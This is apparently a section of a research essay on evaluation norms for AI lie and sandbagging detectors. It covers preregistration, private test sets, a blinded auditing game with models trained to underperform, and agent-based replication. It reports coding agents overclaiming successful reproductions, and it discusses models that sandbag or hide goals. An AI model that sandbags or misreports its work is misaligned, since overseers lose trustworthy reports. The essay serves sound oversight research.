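A team that picks its metric after seeing the results can pick the one on which its detector won. Medicine has tried to prevent this by making researchers declare a trial's main outcome in a public registry beforehand. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published later were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) showed such a benefit.

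Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. The later trials did not test treatments against stronger alternatives, since 64% used a placebo for comparison, up from 60% of the earlier ones. Nearly all of the later trials had industry support, which should have made positive results more likely.

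The gap between earlier and later trials remains when only those whose main outcome was death or a clinical event are compared. Roughly 7 of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. The gap therefore isn't explained by the change in what trials measured, though many of the earlier ones looked at weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, and most of the later ones counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, which may be harder to prevent.

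Registration is therefore a plausible cause of much of the decline, but the study can't isolate its effect. Every trial after the cut-off was registered and none before it was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed, including a shortage of effective new drugs.

The lesson about preregistration from heart trials applies only partly to detectors. A heart trial takes years, so a plan registered at the start almost certainly predates the results. A team can score a probe on a public dataset in an afternoon and register the plan after seeing the results. Preregistration works best when the test data doesn't exist yet or someone else holds it.

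Even without a registry, writing down the metric and threshold in advance takes little effort. The plan should state the target false positive rate, the procedure for setting the threshold, and the calibration data. The Apollo probe and the jailbreak detector calibrated on curated prompts both had a clear target, but their actual false positive rates exceeded it.

Plans also need to allow for unexpected problems. Sauer suggests writing decision rules in advance, such as excluding a method if it fails on more than a set share of the datasets. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examine whether early preregistered psychology papers kept to their plans, and acknowledge that keeping to a plan isn't always feasible. Readers can judge a change if the researchers report it, but a plan offers little protection if nobody compares it with the finished paper.

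### Acceptance before the results

A registered report goes further than preregistration. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Publication therefore doesn't depend on a method outperforming its competitors, and studies in which it does worse get published too.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think the gap is plausibly explained in part by less publication bias and fewer false positives in the registered reports.

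The difference doesn't measure how many of the standard results were false. Psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for findings they already doubt, which would lower the success rate even if the format changed nothing. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) set out to compare registered reports with closely matched standard papers, and noted that relatively little evidence had existed on whether the format works as intended.

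The format is poorly suited to inventing a detector. Inventors learn what to build by trying things and changing their designs, and Sauer points out that such changes are an inherent part of development. The models named in a plan could also become outdated while reviewers are considering it. The format suits independent comparisons much better because the detectors already exist and researchers can specify the datasets, baselines and metrics before they start.

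As a quicker alternative, Sauer suggests that inventors finish their method and then run it on a benchmark another team designed. This applies the logic of the cross-design experiment before publication. It takes little work if the other team has released its materials, though the benchmark may address a slightly different question.

### Private test sets and blinded tests

A private test set stops teams from tuning their detectors to the answers. It also makes them finish a detector before they see its results, which is the order preregistration relies on.

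Hidden test data changed how EleutherAI worked in Aletheia's Quest. Because that data would decide the final ranking, the group cared less about small gains on the public leaderboard. It found that two entries near the top could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. To check how robust its detectors were, it assembled 28 test sets with 6,168 examples, which it has since released.

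Private test sets become less reliable with use, however, because each score the organisers return reveals a little about the hidden data. Teams in the contest could submit to the validation leaderboard every 30 minutes. For the final set, organisers should therefore return only one score per team. A team that can enter many private variants and publish only the best has the same advantage that companies had on Chatbot Arena.

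Keeping a test set secret also makes its errors harder to find. Cooney and colleagues found the likely errors in WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, only because they could read its questions. Organisers can limit both problems by publishing each test set when they retire it and building a new one, but they have to pay for each new set.

In a blinded test, the people who operate the detectors don't know which cases are positive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a suitable design. A red team trained five models, some to underperform on evaluations and others to serve as decoys. Both types could have distracting behaviors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to identify which models were underperforming and on which evaluations.

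The decoys matter as much as the blinding. A detector that reacts to any odd behaviour would flag the decoys as well as the models it is meant to catch. Blinding prevents the blue team from adjusting its threshold until those models stand out, because the team doesn't know which ones they are.

But each case takes a lot of work, so there are few of them. A blue team that judged each of five models by tossing a coin would get all five right 3% of the time and at least four right 19% of the time. A game this small can show that a detector fails badly, but it can't reliably rank two good ones.

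Another form of blinding takes less work because it requires no new models. Sauer describes relabelling the methods A, B and C once the raw scores are in, so that whoever analyses the scores can't favor one method. This requires at least two people, because someone has to know which method is which in case one crashes.

### Reporting variants and uncertainty

If a paper reports every variant the team tried, readers can correct for the chance that one of them succeeded by luck. In the 100-method example, a reader who knew about the five tries could require significance at the 1% level instead of 5%, which would reduce the false wins from about 20 to 90 × (1 − 0.99⁵), or 4.4. Some real improvements would also fail the stricter test.

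No direct evidence shows that such records reduce false claims, though the 288 versions of one cancer benchmark show how much they could reveal. Software can keep the record automatically, but reading it is harder, so Sauer proposes a map that plots each method and each version of the study as a point, with each method closest to the versions in which it did best.

Intervals should reflect how the data was collected. Suppose a detector has an average AUROC of 0.75 on ten unfamiliar kinds of lie, with 100 replies of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.10 between kinds. If the researchers treat the 1,000 replies as independent, they will report a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.78. But someone who wants to know how the detector will do on further kinds of lie has only ten observations:

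0.75 ± 2.26 × 0.10/√10 = 0.68 to 0.82

The calculation takes minutes. Its main drawback is that many small improvements will no longer look convincing. Zeng and colleagues' work on the dependence between folds has already shown that cross-validation needs such corrections.

### Code and checklists

Publishing code lets other people find errors that the inventors missed. The clearest example among safety detectors is the Apollo probe's apparent calibration error. If the Apollo team had kept its code private, outsiders would have seen that their results didn't match the published one, but they wouldn't have known why.

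Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI agent to check 100 randomly chosen papers from one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers, but there were only 8 for which it found code that produced every result it had traced. It reported 609 discrepancies and backed about half of them with checks it had written, which anyone could run. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

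Papers marked "code available" often release only part of their code. For a detector, a useful release would include the data splits, the threshold calculation and the score for each example. The scores are especially important when a study relies on a company's model, because the company may withdraw the model. A company may have good reason not to release a detector of harmful requests, since attackers could practise on it, but it could still let an outside team test the detector.

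Checklists such as REFORMS, a list of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning in science, are supposed to prompt such disclosures. A checklist takes perhaps a few hours to complete and can alert researchers to errors they didn't know about, such as letting test data influence training. But Iversen and colleagues note that people rarely verify the answers. Zeng and colleagues found that invalid significance tests were no less common in journals with stricter policies, which suggests that reporting rules don't help much if nobody checks the analysis.

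A checklist may be more useful to an auditor, as a guide to which claims to test. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) compared audits using authors' completed checklists with audits using blank ones, covering 39 results from ten papers. The authors' answers influenced how the auditing agent planned its investigation and whether it concluded that the authors needed to act. The comparison doesn't show that the answers made the audits more accurate.

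### What coding agents change

Coding agents make it much easier to try many detectors. Two researchers at EleutherAI built and tested about 290 detector modules in roughly a month, using agents to do much of the programming and run experiments in parallel. On the test set from the earlier worked example, the best of 290 equally good detectors would score nearly 0.06 too high by luck, about twice the error for the best of ten.

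EleutherAI's own results probably owe less to luck than that, because many of its modules shared data and most of its leaderboard entries tested hypotheses it had written down beforehand. The hidden final test was also an outside check. A team that reported only its best score would give readers no such protection.

If agents let every team keep trying until it wins, all 100 methods in the example will win and 90% of the wins will be false. One independent replication of each win would leave 8 true and 4.5 false wins, or 36% false, and a second would reduce the false share to about 3%. Replication therefore becomes more valuable when trials are easier to run, and agents can help run the replications.

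It is still uncertain how well AI agents can reproduce published results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one main result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers with released code, data and model weights. Without code, the best rate was 15%. The tests cost $12.21 per run, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so stronger agents may already do better.

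At these success rates, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper. In the 100-method example, an agent that could confirm only 41% of real improvements would reject about six of the ten. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so in the 76 runs that followed the method properly but missed the reported number, they couldn't tell whether the miss came from the agent, chance or the paper.

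Agents' reports of success also need checking. The four agents claimed 128 reproductions, but an automated auditor that examined their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed refutations were wrong. Participants also found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and some authors began making corrections.

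Reproducing a whole paper can be expensive. In July 2026 a company called SAI examined all 168 papers selected for talks at the same conference. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 full reproductions at a median cost of about $8,900 each, and confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims in only eight cases. RECLAIM cost much less, partly because it chose the cheapest experiment that would support each paper's main claim.

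*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a second report on SAI's audit, gives the total as 92 papers, counting only those with at least five checkable claims. It also stresses that failing to reproduce a result isn't evidence of fraud. Some of the code lacked key files, and four papers relied on models no longer online.

Replicators also make choices that can affect their results. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) ran an agent workflow twelve times on four papers. The runs differed in how closely they matched the published numbers and in the rules they used to accept evidence. An agent that can keep changing those rules could "confirm" a false result, just as a method's inventor can find one. Salunkhe and colleagues avoided this by fixing the target, the tolerance and the computing budget before each run.

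All of these projects mainly tested whether a paper's own claims could be confirmed, so they would miss many of the problems with lie detectors. An agent might correctly reproduce an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies, but that result would be weak evidence of how well the detector works on unfamiliar ones. For safety detectors, agents would be more useful if they ran released code on new categories and compared the results with well-tuned baselines. Running a probe takes so little compute that EleutherAI's 28 test sets could serve as a first check on almost any new probe.

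### Places to publish failures

A replication does little good if readers of the original paper can't find it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine-learning conferences generally can't attach a correction to a published paper or force its authors to withdraw it. They propose a track for refutations in which the criticised authors could take part in the review. This could catch unfair attacks but would also take up scarce reviewing time.

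The reproducibility track at NeurIPS is a more modest step. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the track grew out of a challenge that began in 2018, and it accepts studies that use AI to replicate papers or test old claims in new settings. Its first session is at the December 2026 conference, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes what authors claim.

Neutral comparisons could reveal more of the ordinary cases where a method performs worse than its competitors. Boulesteix and colleagues recommend reporting disappointing methods inside large comparisons, because separate papers on every failed idea would overwhelm readers. They also warn that many comparisons use no more than 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few given how much performance varies between them. Combining the results of several comparisons, as medical researchers do with trials, would help.

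### Which norms should come first?

Nobody has measured the gain from each norm for safety detectors, so any ranking is a judgment. This one is for a typical paper that introduces a probe or lie detector, in order of expected gain per unit of cost:

| Rank | Norm | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test on categories left out of training | Large | Low once the data exists |
| 2 | Add a same-source control | Large where shortcuts are likely | Low to moderate |
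| 3 | Fix the metric and threshold procedure first | Moderate | Almost none |
| 4 | Release code, splits and individual scores | Moderate | Low |
| 5 | Tune baselines equally | Moderate | Low for probes, high for large models |
| 6 | Get one independent replication on new data | Very large | Moderate |
| 7 | Report all variants and use suitable intervals | Small to moderate | Low |
| 8 | Use a private test set | Moderate to large | Moderate, with regular renewal |
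| 9 | Publish refutations and neutral comparisons | Moderate but slow | Moderate |
| 10 | Run a blinded auditing game | Large for a few important claims | High |
| 11 | Require a registered report | Uncertain for new detectors | High, mainly through delay |
| 12 | Require a checklist that nobody verifies | Very small | Low |

The first two norms address the causes of the largest known drops in lie detectors' scores, and inventors can apply both before they publish. Fixing the metric and threshold addresses a smaller problem but takes almost no extra work. Releasing code ranks above equal tuning because it also lets outsiders tune the baselines.

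Replication has the largest effect in the 100-method example, but it needs a second team and new data, and would be wasted on detectors that fail tests that need less work. If agents become reliable enough to do most of the work, replication should move towards the top of the ranking. Confidence intervals and records of the variants tried rank lower because the effect of luck is too small to explain drops of 0.2 or 0.3, although they matter more when a paper claims a lead of only a point or two.

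The order also depends on how people will use the detector. A company that uses a probe to choose which conversations to review more closely could reasonably stop after the first five norms. If a developer wants to cite a lie detector as evidence that a powerful model has no hidden goal, the harm from an undetected failure could far outweigh the expense of any of these tests, so independent replication and a blinded test would be worth paying for.
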